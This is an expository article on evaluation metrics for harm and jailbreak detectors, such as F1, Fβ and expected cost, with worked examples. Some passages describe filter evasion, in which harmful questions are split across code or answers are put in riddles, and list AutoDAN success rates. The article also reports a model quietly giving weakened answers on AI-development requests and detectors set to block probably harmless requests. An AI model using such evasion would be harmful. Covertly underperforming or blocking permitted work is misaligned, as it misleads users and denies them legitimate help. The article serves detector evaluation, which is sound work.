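# Choosing Evaluation Metrics for Harmful-Content and Jailbreak Detectors When Errors Have Unequal Costs

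## Detectors, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Companies that run AI chatbots use detectors to find requests they do not want their models to answer, harmful answers, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A detector is a classifier that scores a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation for harm or jailbreaking. Many detectors are guard models, language models trained for this one task. Others are far smaller classifiers that work on the chatbot model's internal activations.

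A detector can miss a harmful item (a false negative) or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one (a false positive). An evaluation metric combines the two kinds of error into one number, so that a developer can choose the best of several detectors. Many metrics do this, and they can rank the same detectors differently. In *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) ran four standard classification methods on two public data sets and ranked them by ten measures. The order changed radically from one measure to another.

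### From a score to a decision

Hand and colleagues describe a classification method as a function that scores each item, together with a threshold. The detector flags any item whose score is above the threshold. The function is learned in training and takes work to change, but whoever deploys the detector can move the threshold at will. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold therefore can't reduce both kinds of error at once, which requires better scores.

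A deployed system may have more than one threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a detector that Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a classifier that runs on the main model's activations and needs very little computation, scores every exchange. Exchanges above a first threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a guard model. The system refuses an exchange only if a weighted sum of the two raw scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the guard model) exceeds a second threshold. The first threshold can be loose because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computation but goes unnoticed by the user.

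Developers can deliberately set a detector's threshold low so that fewer dangerous requests get past, although the detector then also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these probably harmless but blocked requests a "safety margin" in a 2026 post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms as a result.

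The company did something similar in biology and then partly reversed it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind the detector and retrained it, which in testing cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new detector would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. But the 85% counts only flags, and without miss rates from before and after the change, it is unclear how much of the drop came from better scores and how much from a laxer boundary.

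### Prompts, answers and stored conversations

The possible responses to a flag depend on where the detector sits. A prompt filter acts before the main model answers, so the system can refuse a flagged request or send it to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes both responses. The system sends some flagged requests to a less capable model and notifies the user, but it blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The checks also cover files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

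A detector can flag a request without the user knowing. Fortune (2026) reported that for one category of request, help with AI development, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. False alarms of this kind are hard to count because the people affected have no reason to complain.

A filter on answers works on what the main model has written, either after the fact or while the text is still appearing. A flag then withholds the answer or cuts it off midstream. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as

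Filter(LLM(Filter(P))),

where P is the prompt, the inner filter screens the prompt and the outer one screens the answer. On this view a jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past both filters and still produces a harmful answer.

Two filters catch more attacks than one, but fewer than they would if their misses were independent. In one test, Xin and colleagues used an automated attack called AutoDAN on the open model Mistral-7B, which gave a harmful answer 98% of the time without a filter. The guard model Llama Guard flagged 67% of the prompts and 81% of the answers. If its misses on prompts and on answers had been independent, about 6% of the attacks would have passed both checks. In fact 13% did, because attacks that passed the first check were more likely than average to pass the second. Using two filters also produces more false alarms, since either check can flag a harmless exchange.

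Some attacks get past filters that check the prompt and the answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers could scatter a harmful question across computer code, where the prompt filter missed it, or have the model answer in riddles and code words that looked innocent without the question. They responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt as the answer is being written. Paid testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older, separate filters.

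Later review of stored conversations can draw on more text but has less power to intervene, because the user already has the answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for each account, which can expose misuse that looks ordinary one message at a time. A flag at this stage leads to an investigation, a warning or an account closure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists a comparable layer, offline detection, alongside model refusals and real-time classifiers. This kind of review requires stored text, and for business customers, storage depends on the contract. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls.

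The detector's position also determines the unit in which its errors are counted. If a detector raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless exchanges, independently each time, a harmless conversation of twenty exchanges has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Error rates per exchange and per conversation are therefore not comparable.

### Four counts and four rates

To test a detector, an evaluator runs it on items already labeled harmful or harmless and sorts the results into four groups. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it does not flag. The table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix, and evaluators calculate all the basic rates from it.

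| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (true-positive rate, detection rate, sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful items that the detector flags |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate, FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless items that the detector flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged items that are harmful |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | Share of all items that are harmful |

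Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, and it doesn't depend on the detector. Each threshold gives the detector one operating point, which is a pair of recall and false-alarm rate. Hand and colleagues point out that a given test set fixes the number of items in each class, so only two of the four confusion-matrix counts can vary freely. Prevalence and the operating point together determine every other rate.

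Both error counts depend on how the evaluator labels each request, and those labels depend on policy. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It expects to allow many requests in the low-risk category but still blocks a large fraction of them. The same blocks count as false alarms if the evaluator labels that category harmless, and as successes if the evaluator labels it harmful.

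### Two detectors, on a benchmark and on live traffic

Suppose detector A has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, while detector B has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Both detectors classify a benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, and then 1,000,000 items of live traffic, of which 1,000 are harmful. The detectors and the live prevalence of 0.1% are invented.

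| | A, benchmark | B, benchmark | A, live | B, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged (TP) | 950 | 800 | 950 | 800 |
| Misses (FN) | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| False alarms (FP) | 20 | 1 | 19,980 | 999 |
| Harmless items passed (TN) | 980 | 999 | 979,020 | 998,001 |
| Precision | 97.9% | 99.9% | 4.5% | 44.5% |
| Accuracy | 96.50% | 89.95% | 98.00% | 99.88% |

Accuracy, in the last row, is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, or (TP + TN) divided by the total. It is the most familiar measure, and its complement, the error rate, long dominated the research literature. Hand and colleagues cite a survey of published comparisons in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates.

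A is more accurate than B by over six percentage points on the benchmark, but B is more accurate on live traffic. A program that flags nothing would beat both on live traffic, with 99.90% accuracy, because it would be right about all 999,000 harmless items and wrong about only the 1,000 harmful ones. When harm is rare, accuracy depends mostly on how a detector handles harmless text. Accuracy also gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm.

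Accuracy figures still appear in announcements. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that a new Claude classifier for nuclear risks was 96% accurate in testing. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, 96% could mean that the detector misses 8% of the harmful items and raises no false alarms, or that it misses none and flags 8% of the harmless ones. On the example's live traffic, the first detector would raise no false alarms and the second would raise 79,920.

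The precision row moves for a different reason. A and B behave exactly as they did on the benchmark, with the same recall and the same false-alarm rate, but harmless items now outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. With π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When π is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless F is small as well. Hand and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to credit-card fraud. In their example, one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a system correctly classifies 99% of frauds and 99% of legitimate transactions, but 91% of its alerts are wrong.

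| Prevalence | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 32.4% | 89.0% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 44.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 7.4% |

Half of A's flags are right when about one item in 49 is harmful, and half of B's are right when one in 801 is. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a very poor guide to the precision that users and reviewers will see in practice. Balanced sets are common in research. Xin and colleagues, for instance, pair each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic.

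The example also assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same on live traffic as on the benchmark. In practice, both depend on the material. A harmless question about poisons is easier to mistake for a harmful one than a request for a recipe is, so a set of matched prompts will probably show more false alarms than everyday traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Test sets built from difficult cases can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that error rates on one such set, which tests the model without its detectors, "are not representative of average production traffic".

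### How rare harmful traffic is

Because prevalence matters so much, a measured value from real chat traffic would be useful. Anthropic says its monitoring is meant partly to measure the prevalence of particular harms, but its account of that work gives no figures. Developers mostly publish the flag rate, the share of traffic that a detector flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's weapons detector raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. The later version by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic in December 2025. Fortune reports Anthropic's estimate that the restriction on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

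None of these is a prevalence. A flag rate, πR + (1 − π)F, combines correct flags with false alarms and leaves out misses. In the example, A flags 2.09% of live traffic and B flags 0.18%, while the true prevalence is 0.1% for both. A low flag rate sets a ceiling on false alarms. If a detector flags 0.05% of traffic and nearly all traffic is harmless, its false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%. A ceiling on harmful traffic also requires the detector's recall on real harmful requests, which cannot be determined from the flags alone. The 0.1% is therefore an invented round number, and the true prevalence will differ by kind of harm.

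On the example's live traffic, detector A produces 150 fewer misses than detector B but 18,981 more false alarms. A has higher recall, and B has higher precision. Which one has higher accuracy depends on how many harmless items the evaluator happened to include. Which detector is better therefore depends on the measure used.

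## How the F-measure weighs misses against false alarms

The F-measure combines precision and recall in a single score between 0 and 1. Its usual version, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. Researchers often report F1 instead of accuracy when one class is rare, because F1 does not count the many harmless items that a detector correctly passes. On the live traffic in the running example, a program that flags nothing had the best accuracy, but its F1 is zero.

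Like accuracy, F1 implicitly assigns misses a weight relative to false alarms. Accuracy always weights the two equally, but F1's weighting depends on the detector's own F1 score, so it differs between detectors A and B, and between the benchmark and live traffic.

### A measure for document searches

The F-measure comes from document retrieval, the study of systems that search for documents relevant to a query. In that field, precision and recall refer to relevant documents instead of harmful items. C. J. van Rijsbergen combined the two into an effectiveness measure, E, in the *Evaluation* chapter of his 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*. Lower values of E are better, and the F-measure is 1 − E.

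The name came later, and *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces it to the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4), where researchers compared systems that extract structured information from text. Chinchor (1992) proposed the measure there, in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, and called it F. According to a secondhand account that Christen and colleagues quote, the letter was a mistake, because van Rijsbergen's book uses F for a different function. The measure then spread to other fields. The number of publications mentioning it each year has grown about a hundredfold since 1980, and Christen and colleagues found that many of them give no reason for using it, or only that others in the field do.

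In terms of the four counts,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The general version has a parameter, β, which shifts the weight between recall and precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

The F-measure with β = 1 is called F1. Values of β above 1, usually 2, give more weight to recall, and values below 1, usually 1/2, give more weight to precision.

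A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of two numbers, so high recall can't make up for very low precision. On live traffic, detector A has a recall of 95% and a precision of 4.5%. Their arithmetic mean is 49.8%, but A's F1 is only 8.7%. Van Rijsbergen justified this kind of mean by the behavior of searchers, who will give up some precision for more recall, but less willingly the more they have already given up. Christen and colleagues accept this premise but point out that the geometric mean also satisfies it, so the choice of the harmonic mean remains arbitrary.

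True negatives appear in neither formula. This makes sense for a search engine, because a collection can hold any number of irrelevant documents, and often nobody knows how many. If someone adds a million irrelevant pages and the engine correctly leaves them out, the searcher is no better off, so the score should stay the same. Biologists use the same formula, which they call the Dice coefficient, to compare species by their shared traits. They similarly ignore the traits that both species lack, because the list of those is endless.

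Van Rijsbergen did not derive the measure from costs. His chapter leaves out cost-effectiveness; he thought little of importance could be said about it yet.

### How many false alarms one more catch is worth

The cost ratio that Fβ implies follows from its formula. Take a test set with H harmful items. The detector either catches or misses each of them, so FN = H − TP, and the formula becomes

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / (TP + FP + β²H).

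Now hold Fβ at a constant value F and solve for the number of false alarms:

FP = [(1 + β²)/F − 1] × TP − β²H.

At a fixed score F, the number of false alarms plotted against the number of catches is a straight line. For each additional catch, the detector can raise (1 + β²)/F − 1 more false alarms, or 2/F − 1 for F1, and keep the same score. If a change to the detector adds fewer false alarms per additional catch than that, the score goes up, and if it adds more, the score goes down.

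One more catch is one fewer miss, so this exchange rate is also an implied cost ratio. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet proved a stronger version of the result in *Optimizing F-Measures by Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2014). In any set of classifiers, the one with the highest Fβ also has the lowest total cost if a miss costs 1 + β² − F and a false alarm costs F, where F is the highest Fβ in the set. The ratio of these two costs is again (1 + β²)/F − 1. A developer who picks the detector with the highest Fβ has therefore accepted a cost ratio, but can't know what it is until the detectors have been scored, because it depends on F. To maximize Fβ, Puthiya Parambath and colleagues suggest training one classifier for each of many cost ratios and keeping the one that scores highest.

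For detectors A and B, the scores and exchange rates are as follows.

| | F1 | False alarms per extra catch, F1 | F2 | False alarms per extra catch, F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, benchmark | 0.964 | 1.07 | 0.956 | 4.2 |
| B, benchmark | 0.888 | 1.25 | 0.833 | 5.0 |
| A, live | 0.087 | 22.1 | 0.191 | 25.2 |
| B, live | 0.572 | 2.5 | 0.690 | 6.2 |

A has the higher F1 on the benchmark, but B has a much higher F1 on live traffic. On the benchmark, A makes 150 more catches than B and raises 19 more false alarms, or about 0.13 per extra catch. At B's score, one extra catch offsets 1.25 extra false alarms, so A scores higher. On live traffic, the same 150 extra catches come with 18,981 more false alarms, or about 127 per catch. At B's score there, each catch offsets only 2.5, so B scores higher.

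As with precision, only the number of harmless items per harmful one differs between the two settings. A and B have equal F1 when that number is about ten, so A has the higher F1 on a test set with five harmless items per harmful one, and B has the higher F1 on a test set with twenty. Many test sets get their mix from whatever prompts were available.

The exchange rate for F1 rises as the score falls, and it is never below 1 because F1 can't exceed 1. At A's live F1 of 0.087, one catch is worth 22 false alarms. If A's developer removed most of the false alarms and brought F1 up to 0.5, a catch would be worth only 3, even though a missed request would do as much harm as before.

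### The threshold that maximizes F1

Developers also use F1 to set thresholds, by trying many and keeping the one with the highest F1. The exchange rate determines where that threshold falls. Suppose the detector outputs calibrated probabilities, so that 30% of the items it scores at 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Flagging an item with probability s then adds, on average, s catches and 1 − s false alarms. This raises F1 if the number of false alarms per catch, (1 − s)/s, is below the exchange rate, 2/F − 1, or equivalently if s is above F/2.

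Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the detector can reach, so it can never go above 50%. A detector whose best F1 is 0.9 should flag everything with at least a 45% chance of being harmful. If the best F1 is 0.2, the threshold drops to 10%. Lipton and colleagues note that a conventional cost-based threshold is fixed by the costs of the two errors alone, whereas the F1 threshold depends on how well the detector does on the whole batch of items.

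The decision about an item can therefore depend on the other items in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% probability. If every other item has a lower probability, the F1-maximizing rule flags it. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the rule does not flag it. If a chatbot filtered requests this way, whether a user got an answer would depend on what other people asked.

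A weaker detector has a lower best F1 and must flag more items to reach it. Lipton and colleagues show that an uninformative classifier, which gives every item the same score, maximizes F1 by flagging everything, whatever the prevalence. On a balanced benchmark, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, so a published F1 of 0.7 is only slightly better. With 20% harmful items, flagging everything scores 0.333, and at the example's 0.1% prevalence it scores 0.002.

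Lipton and colleagues saw the problem in a system that assigns subject headings to biomedical articles. The system chose from 26,853 headings, most of them rare, and the goal was to maximize the average F1 score across headings. When the system had lost the information it needed to predict a rare heading, the F1-maximizing threshold made it assign that heading frequently. A detector with a separate threshold for each category of harm would have the same problem if its developer tuned it for average F1. Its false alarms would be most frequent in the rare categories it had learned least about.

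*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) gives a similar example from grammar. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb the rest. A program that always labels it a noun, regardless of the sentence, has 100% recall and 90% precision for nouns, which gives an F1 of 0.947. Powers says that developers of language software commonly raised their F-scores by replacing a statistical method with this kind of guess, so a better system could score worse. A detector that flags every prompt would get the same 0.947 on a test set in which 90% of the prompts are jailbreaks.

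### Why β is not a cost ratio

Van Rijsbergen described β as the number of times more importance a user attaches to recall than to precision. He defined it by the point at which a user would trade a small gain in one for an equal loss in the other, which for Fβ is where recall is β times as high as precision. Recall and precision are shares of different totals, and the number of false alarms that corresponds to one percentage point of precision depends on how many items the detector flags. β alone therefore doesn't set the weight of each false alarm, so F5 doesn't necessarily treat a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm.

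The β in the formula is also squared. The exchange rate for F2 is 5/F − 1, which is at least 4, so a developer who chooses F2 because they believe a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm is actually weighting it at least four times as heavily. For F5 the exchange rate is at least 25, and in the example it would be about 47 for detector A on live traffic and about 32 for B.

A more careful developer might try to find the β that corresponds to a known cost ratio c. Avela, in *On Fβ-score and Cost-Consistency in Evaluation of Imbalanced Classification* (2024), proved that there is none. The proof assumes that every miss costs the same, that every false alarm costs the same, and that costs add up, so that with the false alarm as the unit

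total cost = c × FN + FP.

Avela calls a measure cost-consistent if it goes up exactly when total cost goes down. Such a measure must stay the same whenever total cost stays the same. One change that leaves total cost alone is to remove one miss and add c false alarms. Avela works out what this does to Fβ, sets the difference to zero and solves for β:

β² = (c × TP − FP) / H = c − total cost / H.

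Setting the exchange rate equal to c gives the same result. In the equation, the right β depends on total cost, which depends on the detector. Detectors with different total costs therefore need different values of β.

Suppose a miss costs 200 times as much as a false alarm. On live traffic, A has 50 misses and 19,980 false alarms, for a total cost of 29,980. B has 200 misses and 999 false alarms, for a total cost of 40,999. To match the 200:1 cost ratio with 1,000 harmful items, β² would have to be 200 − 29.98 = 170.02 for A and 200 − 41.00 = 159.00 for B. The corresponding values of β are about 13.0 and 12.6.

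These values are close, and either would work for this pair, because any β above about 10 gives A the higher score on live traffic, which agrees with the costs. But a β that works for this pair can misrank other detectors. With β set to 13.0, the right value for A, a variant of B that makes one more catch and 210 more false alarms has a higher Fβ than B, although it costs 10 units more. The developer also has to work out A's total cost to calculate the 13.0, and once the total costs are known, it is simpler to compare those.

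Avela also shows the direction of the error. Fβ makes the right trade-off only for detectors whose total cost is (c − β²) × H. It favors too little recall below that cost and too much above it. For F1 with c = 200 and 1,000 harmful items, the level is 199,000. A program that flags nothing costs 200,000, so F1 favors too little recall for almost any detector worth deploying. This happens with A and B, where A's total cost is 11,019 units lower but its F1 is less than a sixth of B's.

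A common-sense fix is to set β to the square root of the cost ratio, which is about 14.1 here. According to the equation, this is exactly right only when total cost is zero, meaning the detector makes no errors. It is fairly close when total cost is low, and it is a much better guess than 200.

Avela's proof doesn't cover cases where costs don't add up in this simple way, such as when one missed request does far more harm than another. A fixed β is unlikely to do better there. Other measures do agree with total cost, including expected cost and, at one particular cost ratio, informedness (recall minus the false-alarm rate).

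### Equal scores from opposite errors

Two detectors can have the same F1 and make very different errors. Christen and colleagues illustrate this with three classifiers on the same 1,000 items, 300 of them positive. The table treats the positive items as harmful and adds two rows of total costs.

| | Classifier a | Classifier b | Classifier c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged (TP) | 250 | 195 | 280 |
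| Misses (FN) | 50 | 105 | 20 |
| False alarms (FP) | 100 | 12 | 148 |
| Harmless items passed (TN) | 600 | 688 | 552 |
| Precision | 71.4% | 94.2% | 65.4% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 65.0% | 93.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 14.3% | 1.7% | 21.1% |
| F1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 false alarm | 150 | 117 | 168 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 false alarms | 600 | 1,062 | 348 |

Classifier b misses more than a third of the harmful items and flags almost no harmless ones, while c misses one harmful item in fifteen but flags one harmless item in five. They have the same F1 because, at a score of 0.769, one extra catch offsets 1.6 extra false alarms, and the three classifiers differ from one another in exactly that proportion. For instance, a catches 55 more harmful items than b and raises 88 more false alarms. If a miss is actually 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the tie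 is correct. If the two are equally bad, b is the best of the three, but if a miss is 10 times as bad, b's errors are three times as bad in total as c's.

Christen and colleagues acknowledge that any measure that reduces the confusion matrix to one number will produce ties like this. They recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F1. They also warn against using F1 alone in automated tuning, where software tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, because nobody then checks which errors that version makes.

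Christen and colleagues also use classifiers a and b to object that F1 leaves out the harmless items a classifier correctly passes. Classifier b passes 688 of 700 and a passes only 600, yet b gets no higher score. This matters a great deal in medicine, where a would wrongly tell 88 more healthy patients that they might have cancer. The example supports the objection only weakly, because F1 does count those 88 patients as false alarms, and on a fixed test set the number of false alarms determines the number of true negatives. Powers accepts this reply only in part, because it requires knowing the size of the test set and fails for a classifier with no true positives. The problem with F1's comparison of a and b is that it treats one additional catch as making up for 1.6 additional false alarms.

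Omitting true negatives makes F1 more misleading when test sets differ in size or mix. Detector A's live F1 of 0.087 comes from 950 catches, 50 misses and 19,980 false alarms in a million items, a false-alarm rate of 2%. With the same counts in a hundred million items, F1 would still be 0.087, but the false-alarm rate would be 0.02%. That hundredfold difference matters to a company that wants to know what share of its harmless users will get a refusal.

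### Weights that depend on the detector

The relative importance of precision and recall ought to depend on what the detector is for. Hand and Christen (2017), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms*, showed that in F1 it depends on the method under test. Their subject was record linkage, the task of finding records in different databases that refer to the same person or thing. They rewrote F1 as an ordinary weighted average,

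F1 = p × recall + (1 − p) × precision,

and Christen and colleagues give the weight as p = H / (H + TP + FP). The number of harmful items, H, is the same for every detector on a given test set, but TP + FP is the number of items that the detector flags. A detector that flags more items therefore gets less weight on its recall.

On live traffic, A flags 20,930 items, and its recall gets a weight of 4.6%. B flags 1,799, and its recall gets 35.7%. Recall is A's best feature, yet it hardly counts toward A's score. Christen and colleagues compare this shifting weight to measuring with an elastic ruler. They say nobody would call recall twice as important as precision for a neural network and half as important for some other kind of model.

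Hand and Christen's weights vary only because they chose to write a harmonic mean as an arithmetic one, and the original F1 formula is the same for every detector. A defender of F1 could point this out, but the exchange rates lead to the same objection without any rewriting. At A's live score a catch is worth 22 false alarms, and at B's it is worth 2.5.

Christen and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to take an arithmetic mean of precision and recall with fixed weights, which are equal by default. Every detector then gets the same weights, although precision still changes with prevalence and the result is still not a cost. The other is to set the thresholds so that every detector flags the same number of items. This also gives every detector the same weights and makes F1 a fair comparison, but F1 is then unnecessary, because when H and the number of flags are both fixed, the detector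 with the most catches has the best precision, recall and F1, and the lowest total cost.

### Averages over several test sets

Evaluators often test a detector on several data sets and report the average F1. Christen and colleagues object to this, as does Powers, who writes that with an averaged F-measure "we don't know what we are talking about". Recall and precision are proportions, and an average of proportions is still a proportion of something, but F1 is not a proportion of any group of items in the data.

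In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010), Forman and Scholz measured how much F1 depends on the method of averaging. In cross-validation, a researcher splits a data set into parts, called folds, and tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. In one example, a text classifier had to find 15 positive documents among 1,504. Its F1 on the four folds was 100%, 89%, 38% and 50%, which averages to 69%. Averaging precision and recall across the folds and then calculating F1 from those averages gives 73%. Adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all four folds and calculating F1 once gives 58%. Researchers use all three methods and often don't say which one they used.

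To find out which was right, Forman and Scholz simulated a classifier whose true F1 they knew, and repeated the test a million times. Adding up the counts gave nearly unbiased results, while averaging the fold scores gave results that were too low, especially when positives were rare. With only a few positives in each fold, a classifier will sometimes flag nothing and score zero, and that zero lowers the average by more than an unusually good fold can raise it. Some software instead skips the folds where the classifier flags nothing, which makes the results too high. In another of the examples, skipping them raised the average from 67% to 89%.

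Forman and Scholz point out that simple averaging penalizes methods that occasionally flag nothing, and so favors methods that raise more false alarms. This bias is unwelcome when evaluating harm detectors.

Their advice to add up the counts applies to folds of a single data set, which all have about the same mix of positives and negatives, and it doesn't carry over easily to separate benchmarks. Adding up the counts from the example's benchmark and its live traffic gives A an F1 of 0.159 and B 0.696, but these scores mostly reflect the live traffic, which produces almost all of the false alarms. Averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.526 for A and 0.730 for B, which hides that A was better on one of the two sets. Listing the results for each benchmark is safer.

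### F∗, a version with a plain meaning

Precision and recall each estimate a probability, but their harmonic mean is not the probability of anything, so it is hard to say in words what an F1 of 0.8 means. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗*, proposed a transformation that solves this problem:

F∗ = F1 / (2 − F1) = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

F∗, pronounced "F-star", is the number of items that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the number that are harmful, flagged or both. Statisticians have long known this formula as the Jaccard coefficient.

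| | F1 | F∗ |
|---|---|---|
| A, benchmark | 0.964 | 0.931 |
| B, benchmark | 0.888 | 0.799 |
| A, live | 0.087 | 0.045 |
| B, live | 0.572 | 0.400 |

F∗ ranks detectors exactly as F1 does, because a higher F1 increases the numerator of F1 / (2 − F1) and decreases the denominator. F∗ makes a result easier to explain and has the same implied cost ratio as F1. That ratio is easier to see in F∗, because 2/F1 − 1 equals 1/F∗. B's live F∗ of 0.400 means that one catch is worth 1/0.400, or 2.5, false alarms.

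### Where F1 is still usable

The critics see some uses for the F-measure. Powers calls it "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class. Christen and colleagues would consider it only if there is clear evidence that errors on the other class don't matter. Hand, Christen and Kirielle consider it suitable for fields such as document retrieval, record linkage, and fraud detection, where the number of unflagged legitimate transactions can be enormous.

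Reviewing stored conversations is the use of harm detectors that most resembles document search. An investigator reads the conversations that the detector flags and never sees the rest. Precision measures how much of that reading is worthwhile, and recall measures how much of the misuse it uncovers. Neither depends on how many harmless conversations the detector passed. A filter that blocks requests is less like document search, because a false alarm denies a user an answer, and the company needs to know what share of harmless users it turns away.

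A review team can also avoid most of the trouble with F1 by fixing its workload. If the team can read 1,000 conversations a day, it can set each candidate detector's threshold to flag 1,000 a day. All the measures then rank the detectors in the same order, because every detector flags the same number of conversations. If that number also equals the number of harmful conversations, precision, recall and F1 are equal for each detector, and Powers treats this as the case in which the choice of measure stops mattering.

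Elsewhere F1 does little harm if precision and recall stand next to it and the report gives the prevalence of the test set. A reader can then work out the false-alarm rate as

πR(1 − P) / (P(1 − π)),

where P is precision, R is recall and π is prevalence. With detector A's live figures this comes to the original 2%. From there the reader can calculate the total cost for any cost ratio and for any other prevalence. An F1 on its own allows none of these calculations.

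Even in the uses that suit it best, F1 depends on knowing recall, which is hard to measure on live traffic. Powers describes how organizers of early retrieval competitions could not read every document, so they checked only those that at least one competing system had returned. Better systems later found relevant documents that all the earlier ones had missed, but these counted as errors under the organizers' labels. The same could happen to a new harm detector if its developer takes the labels from conversations that an older detector flagged. Every harmful conversation that only the new detector catches would then count as a false alarm and lower its F1.

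## Scoring detectors by expected cost

An F1 score implies a cost ratio between misses and false alarms that depends on the detector and that nobody chooses. To calculate expected cost, the developer first decides how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, then multiplies the number of errors of each kind by their cost and adds the results. The best detector is the one with the lowest total.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) argues that expected cost should be the preferred measure for most, if not all, yes-or-no classification decisions. Statistical learning textbooks all describe it, but Ferrer knew of only two tasks, both in speech processing, where it was standard practice.

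### From four costs to one ratio

A cost matrix assigns a cost to each of the four possible outcomes of a decision about one item. Suppose a detector selects conversations for human review. Reading a conversation costs 1 unit, and missing a harmful one costs 201.

| | Harmful item | Harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 1 | 1 |
| Detector passes it | 201 | 0 |

A correct flag also costs 1, because the reviewer has to read the conversation either way.

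In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) sets two conditions for a reasonable cost matrix. Missing a harmful item must cost more than catching it, and flagging a harmless item must cost more than passing it. If only one condition fails, the lowest-cost policy is either to flag every item or to pass every item, so a detector is no use.

Elkan points out that multiplying all four costs by the same positive number only changes the unit, and adding the same amount to all four only changes the baseline. Neither affects which decision is best. For decisions, a single number matters:

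c = (cost of a miss − cost of a catch) / (cost of a false alarm − cost of a correct pass).

In the table, c is (201 − 1)/(1 − 0), or 200. Avela shows that on a fixed test set, c × FN + FP ranks detectors in the same order as the full four-cost total. On the example's live traffic, the four-cost total is 30,980 for detector A and 41,999 for detector B. The simpler sum gives 29,980 and 40,999. Each is 1,000 lower because the simpler sum omits the cost of reading the 1,000 harmful conversations, which even a perfect detector would incur.

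It is easy to measure the four costs from different baselines by mistake. In Elkan's example, a public data set on German bank loans, the cost matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. But the 1 is a profit the bank failed to make, so a repaid loan should count as a gain of 1, and a refusal should cost 0 whether or not the applicant would have repaid. In both versions, a wrong loan adds 5 times as much cost over the correct decision as a wrong refusal does, so the mistake does not change which of two classifiers is better on the same applicants. However, it distorts comparisons between groups of applicants. Suppose one group of four has one applicant with each outcome, and another has four who receive loans and repay them. The bank loses 4 units on the first group and gains 4 on the second,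 a difference of 8, but the flawed matrix gives a difference of 6.

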